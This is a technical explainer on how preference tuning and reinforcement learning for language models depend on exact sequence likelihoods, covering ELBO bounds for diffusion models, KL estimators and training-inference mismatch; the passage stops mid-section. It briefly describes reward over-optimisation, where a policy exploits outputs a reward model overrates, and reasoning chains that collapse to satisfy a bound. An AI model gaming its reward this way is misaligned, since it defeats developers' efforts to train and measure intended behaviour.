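# How alignment methods depend on computable likelihoods, and what changes for diffusion, energy-based and world models

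## Sequence likelihoods and the models that cannot compute them

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output, and these probabilities add up to 1. The probability of a whole output is its sequence likelihood. Alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend, relies heavily on sequence likelihoods. Developers raise the likelihood of answers that people preferred and lower the likelihood of answers they rejected. They compare likelihoods before and after training to measure how much the model has changed, and some oversight tools use them too.

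For the models behind most chatbots, a sequence likelihood is tractable, meaning that a computer can calculate it exactly and fast enough to use in training. Sequence likelihoods are intractable or undefined for several other kinds of model. Diffusion language models start from blank or scrambled text and fill in many words at once, and a lower bound on the likelihood is usually used instead. Energy-based models rank outputs without assigning them probabilities. World models predict how an environment will change, and some predict vectors of continuous numbers without defining a probability.

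Likelihoods of long texts are tiny, so practitioners work with their natural logarithms. An output with probability 0.25 has a log-likelihood of about −1.386. A probability of 1 has a logarithm of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative logarithms.

### The chain rule

Most language models are autoregressive: they write from left to right, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The chain rule of probability splits the likelihood of a text with L tokens into L factors:

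$$p(x) = p(x^1)\; p(x^2 \mid x^1)\; p(x^3 \mid x^1, x^2) \cdots p(x^L \mid x^1, \dots, x^{L-1})$$

Here $x^i$ is the token at position i, and the prompt, which the formula omits, comes before the first token. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) correctly describes this product as exact, because the chain rule holds for any probability distribution. At each position, the network assigns probabilities that sum to 1 over its vocabulary. This requires a sum over perhaps 262,000 tokens, which a modern chip computes easily. Since each factor sums to 1 over the possible tokens at its position, the product sums to 1 over all texts, and there is no need to enumerate them.

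Writing a text this way is slow because each token depends on the ones before it, so the model needs a separate forward pass (one run of the network over its input) for every token. Evaluating an existing text is much faster. The network processes all the tokens at once, and its attention mechanism prevents each position from using later ones, so the output at position five is exactly the prediction for token six given the first five. A single pass therefore produces all L factors, and adding the logarithms of the probabilities of the tokens that actually occur gives the log-likelihood. *Continuous diffusion language models* (2026), an essay on the history of these designs, cites the same parallelism, under the name teacher forcing, as part of the reason autoregressive training scaled so well. The calculation is also differentiable, so a training method can directly raise or lower the log-likelihood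 of a chosen text.

### Masked diffusion, step by step

A masked diffusion language model does not generate text in a fixed order. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes two processes, one that destroys text and one that restores it.

The network learns by restoring damaged text. The training program takes a clean text, draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a blank (the mask) with probability t, independently of the others. At t = 0.3, it masks about three tokens in ten. The network sees the damaged text and outputs, for every blank position, a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Training rewards it for giving high probability to the original tokens. BERT, Google's 2018 text encoder, was trained in a similar way. The main difference is the random masking rate, which teaches the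 network to work from text that is almost complete, almost entirely masked, or anywhere in between.

The model starts with a text that is all blanks and makes predictions for every blank in one forward pass. The sampler, the procedure that turns predictions into an output, then picks some positions and draws tokens for them. The network runs again on the partly filled text, and the process repeats until no blanks remain. Samplers differ mainly in how they pick positions. A common choice is to fill the positions where the network is most confident, and according to Kuleshov and colleagues, every open-source diffusion model uses some heuristic of this kind. Most current systems also work in blocks, finishing one stretch of text before they begin the next, which lets them write outputs of any length.

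Filling several positions in one pass makes sampling fast, but the sampler draws those tokens independently, so none of them can depend on the others. Kuleshov and colleagues give the example of a model that could write "she sells" or "they sell" but instead produces "she sell".

The likelihood gets into trouble because a finished text no longer reveals how it came about. The series of partly filled texts between the blank start and the output is a denoising path, and many paths end in the same text. Turok, Schiff and colleagues (2026), in *DUEL*, write the probability of a text x as a sum over every order σ in which the sampler could have filled it:

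$$p(x) = \sum_{\sigma} \prod_{\text{steps}} \big(\text{probability of picking these positions}\big) \times \big(\text{probability of these tokens}\big)$$

An autoregressive model has one path per text, so its sum has one term. Here the sum for a text of L tokens has more than L! terms, because there are L! orders that fill one position at a time, and orders that fill several at once also count. A text of two tokens has three orders (left first, right first, both together). For a block of 256 tokens, 256! already has 507 digits. Each order also needs its own forward passes, because the network receives a different series of partly filled texts. *Efficient and Stable Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this sum as the reason for training on a bound instead of the log-likelihood.

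### The evidence lower bound

The usual substitute is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, a quantity that a program can estimate and that never exceeds the log-likelihood. For a prompt x and an output y of L tokens, *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) states it as follows:

$$\text{ELBO}(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{t}\,\mathbb{E}_{y_t}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\,:\,y_t^i \text{ blank}} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid y_t, x)\right] \;\le\; \log p(y \mid x)$$

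Computing the bound involves drawing a masking rate t, masking tokens at that rate to get the damaged text $y_t$, adding up the network's log-probabilities for the missing tokens, dividing by t, and averaging over many draws. *DiffScore* (2026) explains that dividing by t gives every masking rate the same weight, because about tL tokens are missing at rate t and the sum therefore has about tL terms. In practice, programs sample only a handful of rates and masks, so the estimate has random error in addition to the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood.

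Turok and colleagues show that the ELBO also equals the average log-probability of the text over all orders of filling in its tokens one at a time, with each order equally likely. The true log-likelihood for a sampler that picks its order this way is the logarithm of the average probability. An average of logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so the ELBO is at or below the true log-likelihood, and the gap is the log-likelihood minus the ELBO.

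Two tokens are enough to see it. Suppose a model writes the text AB by choosing at random which position to fill first.

| Filling order | First token | Second token | Probability of AB | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| B, then A | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −2.303 |

Each order comes up half the time, so the true probability of AB is (0.4 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.386. The ELBO averages the two logarithms instead, which gives −1.609, the logarithm of 0.2. This is 0.223 below the true value.

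The formula with 1/t gives the same answer. At masking rate t, the probability that both tokens are masked is t². Dividing by t gives this case a weight of t, which averages to one half over all rates. The probability that only A is masked is t(1 − t), and dividing by t gives a weight of 1 − t, which also averages to one half. The same holds when only B is masked. So the ELBO is half the sum of log 0.5, log 0.2, log 0.5 and log 0.8, which is −1.609.

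Turok and colleagues prove that the gap is zero exactly when every order gives the text the same probability. The orders would agree if the network's predictions all came from one distribution over two-token texts, because the chain rule works in either direction. In the example the predictions do not, and the network makes AB four times as likely in one order as in the other. The gap measures this disagreement, so training that raises the ELBO may only reduce the disagreement and leave the true probability at 0.25.

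### A bound for a sampler that hardly anyone runs

A less obvious weakness of the ELBO is that it bounds the log-likelihood under a sampler that fills positions in random order. Large models do not use that order because it produces worse text, and the same network defines a different distribution under a different sampler. In the example, always filling the left position first gives AB a probability of 0.4, while starting on the right gives 0.1. Filling both at once multiplies the two opening predictions, 0.5 × 0.2, and also gives 0.1. The logarithm of 0.1 is −2.303, which is below the ELBO of −1.609, so the ELBO is not a lower bound on the log-likelihood under either of the last two samplers.

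The likelihood also becomes computable if the sampler picks positions by a deterministic rule, such as most confident first, because every order but one then has probability zero and the sum over orders shrinks to one term. DUEL, a method from Turok and colleagues, replays generation on a given text. At each step, the rule picks positions, and DUEL records the probability the network gave the true tokens there before revealing them. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the exact log-likelihood under that rule, and the network needs no retraining.

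In their measurements on the Wikitext corpus, the 8-billion-parameter diffusion model LLaDA has a perplexity of 15.29 by the ELBO and 14.50 by the exact method. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better, and the autoregressive Llama 3 of the same size scores 7.94. Earlier work had concluded that masked diffusion needs about 16 times the training compute of an autoregressive model to predict text equally well. With exact likelihoods, the estimate falls to about 9 times. This lower estimate assumes strict left-to-right filling, which gives up the freedom of order that diffusion models are designed to use, so it is better read as a correction to the measurement than as the compute a model needs in normal use.

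The multiple-choice results may be more relevant to alignment, because preference training also relies on likelihoods to rank answers. A model can answer multiple-choice questions by picking the option with the highest likelihood, so the test shows whether an estimate ranks outputs correctly. LLaDA's average accuracy over six benchmarks was 54.3% with the ELBO. With exact likelihoods, it rose to 56.8% under confidence-based filling and 58.5% under left-to-right filling. The network was the same in all three cases, but the ELBO had ranked some wrong answers above right ones.

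Small errors per token also add up over a text. In the largest of the compute comparisons the two estimates differ by 0.072 per token in log-likelihood. Over 256 tokens that would come to about 18, or a factor of tens of millions in probability. (This difference mixes the gap with the change of sampler, so it is not a measurement of the gap alone.)

Computing the exact likelihood takes one forward pass per filling step, whereas an autoregressive model needs one pass in total. Turok and colleagues consider the extra computation worthwhile for final evaluations of long texts but excessive for monitoring training. The method also fails for samplers that pick positions at random and for those that blank out and rewrite tokens they have already placed. Many recent systems rewrite tokens so that they can correct mistakes.

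### Scores, energies and the normalising constant

Diffusion models were first developed for images, where the data are continuous. They rely on the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the data. For a noisy image, the score shows how to change each pixel slightly to make the image more probable. A model that has learned scores can turn noise into an image by taking many small steps in that direction, without computing how probable the image is. Text has no such gradient because tokens are discrete, so a token like "cat" can't be changed slightly. Continuous diffusion models for language therefore turn each token into a vector and add noise to the vectors. Some then round the result to the nearest token, and Google DeepMind points out that with hard rounding, the likelihood bounds that hold for continuous data are no longer exact.

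An energy is a single number E(x) that a network attaches to a whole output, with low energy standing for a good one. To turn energies into probabilities, take exp(−E(x)) for each output and divide by the sum of these values over all outputs:

$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} e^{-E(x')}$$

The sum Z is the normalising constant. With three possible outputs at energies 1, 2 and 3, Z is 0.553 and the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 262,000, the sum has around 10 to the power 1,387 terms. But two outputs to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when one compares them, and the difference in their log-probabilities is the difference in their energies with the sign reversed. The score doesn't depend on Z either, because the gradient of a constant is zero. Kuleshov and colleagues also face the problem of computing a normalising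 constant when they steer a diffusion model towards a desired property. They can sum over the vocabulary for a single token, but need additional techniques for a full sequence.

What comes cheaply therefore depends on the kind of model.

| Kind of model | Drawing a sample | Probability of a given output | Comparing two outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | One pass per token | Exact, in one pass | Exact |
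| Masked diffusion | A few passes per block | A lower bound; exact under a fixed filling rule, at one pass per step | Difference between two estimated bounds |
| Continuous diffusion | Many small denoising steps | Usually a bound | The score shows which small changes help |
| Energy-based | Slow search over outputs | Unknown without Z | Exact, one energy each |

Some models that don't generate from left to right can still compute likelihoods. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, singles out flow-based models for their exact likelihoods. These models transform noise into data through reversible steps.

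### Diffusion language models in late 2026

Until recently, all this concerned small research models. In *LLaDA2.0*, Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) scaled masked diffusion to 100 billion parameters and also trained a 16-billion version. They started with trained autoregressive models, which amount to block diffusion with blocks of one token. They widened the blocks in stages to 4,096 tokens, then narrowed them again so the model could generate text quickly. To train the result on human preferences, they had to rebuild the training objective on the model's reconstruction loss.

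*DiffusionGemma* (O'Donoghue and Flennerhag, 2026) announced Google's open-weight diffusion language model on 10 June 2026. The model has 25.2 billion parameters, uses about 3.8 billion of them at a time, and writes blocks of 256 tokens in around 12 forward passes. Google DeepMind measured roughly 1,500 tokens per second on a single Nvidia H100 chip, at some loss of quality compared with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which the team converted it. Its noise consists of random tokens rather than blanks, and it can revise any token while it is working on the block. This design also has an ELBO, but it has no single order in which tokens are filled in. The model can still write from left to right, and the chain rule applies again in that mode, but the resulting likelihood is for left-to-right generation, not for the diffusion sampler that makes the model fast.

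Mercury 3, a commercial model, followed on 19 October 2026. Inception's *Diffusion at Scale* reports that it is more than 40 times the size of the first Mercury and generates 1,068 tokens per second. In the company's own benchmark tests, it outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the fast, cheap models of OpenAI and Anthropic, while running four to eight times faster. It also beats Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash in those tests, according to Constantin (2026) in *Inception's Mercury 3*. These rivals are not their makers' strongest models, and Kuleshov and colleagues note that nobody has yet trained a diffusion model with the parameters, data and compute of a frontier autoregressive one. Still, alignment already matters in practice for Mercury 3, because companies use it for customer support, tutoring and web browsing.

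Researchers have also returned to continuous diffusion for text, which they had almost entirely abandoned in late 2023. *Large Language Continuous Diffusion Models* (Mardani, 2026) presents Sigma, whose 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions perform competitively with masked diffusion models on mathematics and coding benchmarks.

*Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Liu, 2026) describes Uno, a model with two sets of weights that could avoid part of the problem. The autoregressive weights define the probability distribution, and a light diffusion component only speeds up sampling from it, to as much as three times the base model's speed. The 8-billion-parameter version beats both DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2 on every benchmark tested in tool use, coding and long-context reasoning. Because the distribution is still autoregressive, its likelihoods stay exact and existing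 alignment methods should apply unchanged. This may be enough for developers who want diffusion only for its speed. It does less for those who want a model that revises its own text or fills in the middle of a document. For such models, Kuleshov and colleagues still list estimating likelihoods across filling orders among the open problems of training.

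## Where preference tuning uses token probabilities

Preference tuning takes a language model that can already follow instructions and trains it to write answers that people rate more highly. The model in training is the policy. The reference model is a frozen copy of it from before the training. Most methods pursue the same goal, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues set out in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). For a prompt x, the policy π should maximise

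$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's outputs. The reward r can come from a program that checks answers or from a reward model, a network that developers fit to human comparisons of answers. The second term is the KL divergence, the average log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's probability over the policy's own outputs. The number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model.

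The penalty is there because a reward model is reliable only on outputs like those in its training data. With enough training, the policy finds outputs that the reward model overrates, so the measured reward keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty keeps the answers varied and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) treat KL divergence as a budget and plot reward against it. In their runs, a larger β gave more reward per unit of KL divergence but less improvement in a fixed number of steps. In one run the reward dipped slightly late in training, much as in over-optimisation, which they attribute to a mismatch between the training objective and the reward they were monitoring.

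### The optimum

The best possible policy for this goal has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Putting this expression into the goal turns it into

$$\beta \log Z(x) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*\big)$$

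The first part does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the maximum is at π = π\*, which is the reference model reweighted by exp(reward/β).

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with reference probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. At β = 1 the optimal probabilities are 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.30. At β = 0.25 they are 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95, with a divergence of 2.02. If the reward model mistakenly gave a bad answer the reward of 2, the policy at β = 0.25 produces that answer 95% of the time.

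Z has too many terms to add up, like the normalising constant of an energy-based model, so nobody can compute π\* for a real model. Developers instead train the model towards π\*, using either reinforcement learning or a loss that doesn't contain Z.

### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, takes the second route. Its data are pairs of answers in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of this preference is σ(r(x, $y_w$) − r(x, $y_l$)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The derivation replaces each reward with β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z. Both answers have the same prompt and so the same Z, which cancels in the subtraction. Putting the trainable policy in place of π\* and maximising the likelihood of the recorded preferences gives the loss for one pair:

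$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big)$$

Here ℓ(y) is the log-ratio of an answer, its log-likelihood under the policy minus its log-likelihood under the reference model. Computing the loss therefore takes four log-likelihoods. Here is a made-up pair:

| | Under the policy | Under the reference model | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −42 | +2 |
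| Rejected answer | −37 | −36 | −1 |

The difference between the log-ratios is 3. With β = 0.1, the loss is −log σ(0.3) = 0.554, down from 0.693 before training, when the policy equalled the reference model and both log-ratios were zero. Training has moved the policy in the right direction, but the policy still makes the rejected answer about 20 times (e³) as likely as the preferred one, because the reference model favoured the rejected answer much more strongly. The loss would stay at 0.554 if both of the policy's log-likelihoods fell by 10, because it depends only on the difference between the log-ratios.

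*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) shows that at the optimum of this training, the policy's odds between two answers equal the reference model's odds times the human preference odds raised to the power 1/β. If three people in four prefer the first answer, the preference odds are 3, and with β = 0.1 they are raised to the power 10, which gives 59,049. The reference model's odds in the example are e^(−6), so the optimal policy makes the preferred answer about 146 times as likely as the rejected one. These ratios, taken over all outputs, determine the whole distribution, so DPO doesn't need a reward model or Z.

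DPO therefore has the same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. Kim and colleagues note that training often fails to reach that optimum because models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit. The constraint enters only through the reference model's log-likelihoods, and the loss does not measure how far the policy has drifted on outputs outside the data.

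### KTO and SimPO

KTO and SimPO, two variants from 2024, change which likelihoods enter the loss. *From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) says that KTO generalises beyond preference pairs and that SimPO removes the reference model.

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) learns from single answers labeled good or bad. It subtracts a baseline from the answer's log-ratio, then trains the policy to raise the result for good answers and lower it for bad ones. The baseline is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, so an answer counts as a gain only if its log-ratio exceeds the policy's overall drift from the reference model.

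SimPO divides the policy's log-likelihood of each answer by the answer's length, compares the two results directly, and requires the preferred answer's value to be higher by a margin. If the preferred answer above has 25 tokens and the rejected one has 20, their values are −1.6 and −1.85 per token, so the preferred answer's is already higher. Dropping the reference model saves memory but removes the limit on how far the policy can drift from it, as well as the link to the optimum above.

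The methods also differ in which likelihood errors they tolerate. Suppose the preferred answer's log-likelihood were underestimated by 5 under both the policy and the reference model. DPO and KTO would be unaffected, because the error cancels in the log-ratio, but SimPO's value for that answer would fall from −1.6 to −1.8, and the answer's lead would almost vanish. If the error affected only the policy, DPO's difference would fall from 3 to −2, and training would treat the pair as misranked. Versions of DPO and KTO that use the ELBO rely on errors cancelling between the policy and the reference model.

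### PPO and GRPO

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes outputs (rollouts), a reward model or checker scores them, and an update raises the likelihood of those that scored well. The simplest method, REINFORCE, makes one update and then collects new rollouts. Because writing rollouts is slow, PPO (proximal policy optimisation, 2017) makes several updates with each batch. After the first of these the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch, and PPO corrects for this with a ratio for every token:

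$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y^t \mid x, y^{<t})}, \qquad \text{objective: } \min\big(\rho_t A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

Here A is the advantage, which measures how much better the output did than expected. Suppose a token in a good answer had probability 0.20 under the old policy and has 0.26 now. The ratio is 1.3, which is above the limit of 1.2 set by ε = 0.2, so the gradient for this token is zero and no longer pushes its probability up in further updates on the batch. Clipping limits the size of a step, but not the total drift over thousands of steps.

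PPO trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) drops that network. It samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward to get that answer's advantage. If correct answers to a mathematics question get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0, and two of four answers are correct, the advantages are +0.5 for the correct answers and −0.5 for the others. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (Ou, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes GRPO as widely adopted, and in 2026 GRPO and its relatives are the usual starting point for training on tasks with checkable answers.

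GSPO, a related method, uses a single probability ratio for the whole output. It divides the log-ratio by the output's length before exponentiating, because the raw ratio would be too extreme to use. If the new policy's log-probabilities are higher by 0.01 per token, the raw ratio for a 2,000-token output is e^20, or about 485 million. Dividing by length makes it about 1.01.

### Estimating the KL penalty

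Computing the KL divergence exactly requires averaging over all possible outputs, which is infeasible even for an autoregressive model. Programs instead estimate it from rollouts, using one of three formulas. If ℓ is again the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, these are k1 = ℓ, k2 = ℓ²/2 and k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ. For a vocabulary of two tokens, to which the policy assigns probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and the reference model 0.3 and 0.7, the true divergence is 0.192.

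| Estimator | Value on first token | Value on second token | Average | Gradient when added to the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.693 | −0.560 | 0.192 | Zero on average |
| k2 | 0.240 | 0.157 | 0.207 | Correct |
| k3 | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.192 | That of a different divergence |

k3 gives the best estimates, since its average is correct and it varies little between tokens, but training uses gradients, and the ranking is different for gradients. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the results in the last column. The gradient of a log-probability averages to zero over the policy's own outputs because probabilities sum to 1, so adding k1 to the loss has no effect on average. The average gradient of k3 is that of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, which averages over the reference model's outputs instead of the policy's.

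*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) also finds that using k1 in the loss amounts to training with no penalty and some added noise. A developer could therefore log correct KL values and still have no protection against drift. Subtracting k1 from the reward, as PPO-based training traditionally does, gives the correct gradient on average. k3 gives a biased gradient whether it is used in the loss or the reward.

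Recent work often uses a small KL penalty or none. Tang and colleagues use β = 0.001, mainly to stop the output format from collapsing and to limit drift from noisy updates. The GRPO objective in *Rethinking Training—Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has no KL term. Omitting the penalty is easier to justify when a program checks the answers, since a checker is harder to exploit than a reward model, but it leaves clipping as the only explicit limit on policy changes.

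| Method | Quantity it needs | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ratio of new to old probability, for each token | Limited step size |
| GRPO | The same ratio; GSPO uses one length-normalised ratio per output | Limited step size |
| KL penalty | Log-ratio to the reference model, averaged over the policy's outputs | Limited drift, and with it protection from over-optimisation |
| DPO | Difference between two sequence log-ratios | Same optimum as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty |
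| KTO | One sequence log-ratio and a baseline | Learning from single labels, with the reference model as an anchor |
| SimPO | Two absolute log-likelihoods, each divided by length | The ranking of the two answers |

### Two engines, two probabilities

In principle, an autoregressive model can compute all of these quantities exactly. In practice, reinforcement learning runs the model in two programs. An inference engine such as vLLM generates the rollouts quickly, and a training engine computes the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at every step, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The rollouts are therefore slightly off-policy, meaning they come from a different distribution than the one being trained.

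*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolates the effect with VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities match the training engine's bit for bit. The first test used REINFORCE on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. With the vLLM engine, the training reward reached 0.574, began to fall after step 280 and ended at 0.255. With VeXact, it rose to 0.753. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the vLLM run ended at 0.067 and the VeXact run at 0.534. The runs differed only in their inference engine, so rounding differences were enough to make training with vLLM fail.

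GRPO was no safer in tests on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its ratio needs the old policy's probability, which can be recomputed by the training engine or taken from vLLM's record. When the training engine recomputed it, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 within 650 steps, recovered somewhat and then collapsed to almost zero. With the recorded probability, the reward dropped to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, it stayed near 0.93. The recorded probability is the right denominator, but the gradient still improves the policy as the training engine computes it, while vLLM generates the answers. In a check of the first ten steps, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the direction opposite to the sign of their advantage, compared with none under VeXact.

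Estimates of the KL divergence between the new and old policy were also a poor warning sign. In the recomputed version, they stayed close to those of the healthy run for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling.

Yu and colleagues measured the mismatch on about 12 million tokens from each of two older Qwen1.5 models, one mixture-of-experts and one dense (every token passes through the whole network). They compared log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), because disagreement on this scale hardly depends on how confident the model is. A difference of 1 can turn a probability of 0.5 into 0.27. The engines differed by more than 1 on 0.028% of the dense model's tokens, with a maximum of 2.13, and on 1.13% of the mixture-of-experts model's tokens, with a maximum of 19.38. The mixture-of-experts model's differences are larger partly because rounding can change which subnetworks a token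 goes through. The engines used different subnetworks in an average of 3.69 of the 24 layers, and used the same ones in every layer at only 8% of positions. Even at those positions, the spread was about three times that of the dense model, so routing can't be the whole explanation.

The obvious correction is to weight each token by its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. This is unbiased, but a few tokens get enormous weights and swamp the gradient. Truncated importance sampling (TIS) therefore caps the weight at a fixed value, and IcePop discards tokens whose weight falls outside a fixed range. Yu and colleagues propose calibrated importance sampling (CIS), which uses a cap of 1 + 2.3(1 − p). The cap is 2.15 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1.02 for one with probability 0.99. It tightens because a given disagreement in log-odds changes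 the weight of a confident token much less. They trained three mixture-of-experts models on school-level mathematics and report average accuracy over five benchmarks, in per cent:

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 28.93 | 35.21 | 67.84 |
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact weight | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| TIS | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
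| IcePop | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
| CIS | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |

Correcting the mismatch helps, and on the first model CIS nearly triples the gain from training. The ranking among the better corrections is less certain, because each method had three training runs and CIS's lead over IcePop is often about as large as the variation between runs. The uncorrected models also improved here instead of collapsing, so the damage from the mismatch depends heavily on the set-up. In the VeXact experiments, a cap on individual tokens worked best when combined with discarding whole outputs whose total mismatch was too large. This combination came close to the run with no mismatch.

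The likelihood each engine computes for a text is exact only under that engine's own distribution, and in training the text comes from the other engine. Diffusion models have a similar but larger mismatch when the ELBO applies to one sampler and another generates the text.

### The sum over hidden reasoning

Rounding errors have engineering solutions. Reasoning models pose a more basic difficulty, since they write a long chain of thought before the answer and many different chains can lead to the same answer. The probability of an answer a is a sum over all possible chains c:

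$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_{c} \pi(c \mid x)\; \pi(a \mid x, c)$$

Each term is exact and takes little compute, but there are far too many terms to add up. This sum has the same form as the sum over filling orders in a diffusion model.

GRPO mostly avoids the problem because it treats the chain of thought and the answer as one output, whose likelihood can be computed exactly. The reward depends only on the answer. The KL penalty on the whole output also limits how far the distribution of answers can move from the reference model's, because the divergence between two joint distributions over chains and answers is at least as large as the divergence between their distributions over answers alone.

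Reasoning chains are a bigger problem for DPO. People compare final answers, so Zhu and colleagues argue that the correct loss would use the probability of each answer summed over all the chains that could lead to it. The usual substitute is the likelihood of the answer together with one sampled chain. Chains are long and vary a lot, which makes the gradients noisy. Zhu and colleagues mix this loss with a second one, computed on answers written with reasoning switched off, which is less noisy but ignores the reasoning. The mixture beat the best alternative by up to 7.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 6.8 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of chat quality. They also prove that the best mixture is at least as accurate as either loss alone, but the formula for its weight contains the gradient of the correct loss, which is intractable, so developers have to choose the weight by experiment.

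Tang and colleagues train on a lower bound instead. Their method, JEPO, uses Jensen's inequality, just as the ELBO does:

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\pi(a \mid x, c)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[\log \pi(a \mid x, c)\big]$$

Suppose the policy writes one of two chains with equal probability, and the reference answer then has probability 0.9 after the first and 0.1 after the second. The answer's true log probability is ln 0.5 = −0.693, while the bound with one sampled chain is −1.204. The gap equals the KL divergence from the policy's distribution over chains to the distribution of chains given the reference answer, and it is large when the policy often writes chains that do not lead to that answer. Averaging the probabilities from several chains before taking the logarithm tightens the bound. With two sampled chains it rises to −0.949, and it approaches the true value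 as the number of chains grows.

The gradient of the bound has two parts. One rewards each chain with the log-likelihood it gives the reference answer, and the other raises that log-likelihood directly, as in supervised training. JEPO needs no checker, so it can learn from proofs and other answers that a program cannot verify. On the MATH dataset, the version with four chains did about as well on held-out problems as reinforcement learning with a checker. On a dataset where the checker fails on at least 40% of the answers, JEPO scored somewhat higher when a language model helped with the grading. It also gave held-out reference proofs a higher likelihood than supervised fine-tuning did, but nobody graded the proofs that the model wrote.

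A bound is unnecessary if the objective is the answer's probability rather than its logarithm. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) presents VeriFree, which rewards each reasoning chain with the probability of the reference answer given that chain. The average of this reward over sampled chains is an unbiased estimate of the true sum. However, long answers have probabilities so close to zero that the reward provides no usable signal. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compared the options on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models. VeriFree made no progress on long answers, and only log-probability rewards worked in every setting. *GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-likelihood of the correct answer as a reward, because marking an answer right or wrong gives little information about the quality of the reasoning.

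Kwiatkowski and colleagues are less encouraging about proofs than Tang and colleagues. On long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that log-probability rewards only matched supervised fine-tuning, and the chains of thought shrank to almost nothing and stayed that way. *RLP* (2025), which applies the same bound to pretraining, proves that the bound is tight only when the predicted probability is the same after every chain, as when the model ignores its reasoning. A policy can therefore make the bound tight by making its reasoning irrelevant. That would fit the shrinking chains, although Kwiatkowski and colleagues have only hypotheses about the cause.

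## Preference pairs with a lower bound in place of the likelihood

DPO needs four log-likelihoods for every preference pair, and a masked diffusion model can't compute any of them cheaply enough for training. The usual solution is to put an ELBO in each of the four places. If B(y) is the ELBO of an answer y, the loss for one pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(s), \qquad s = \beta\,\big[\,(B_{\pi}(y_w) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_w)) - (B_{\pi}(y_l) - B_{\text{ref}}(y_l))\,\big]$$

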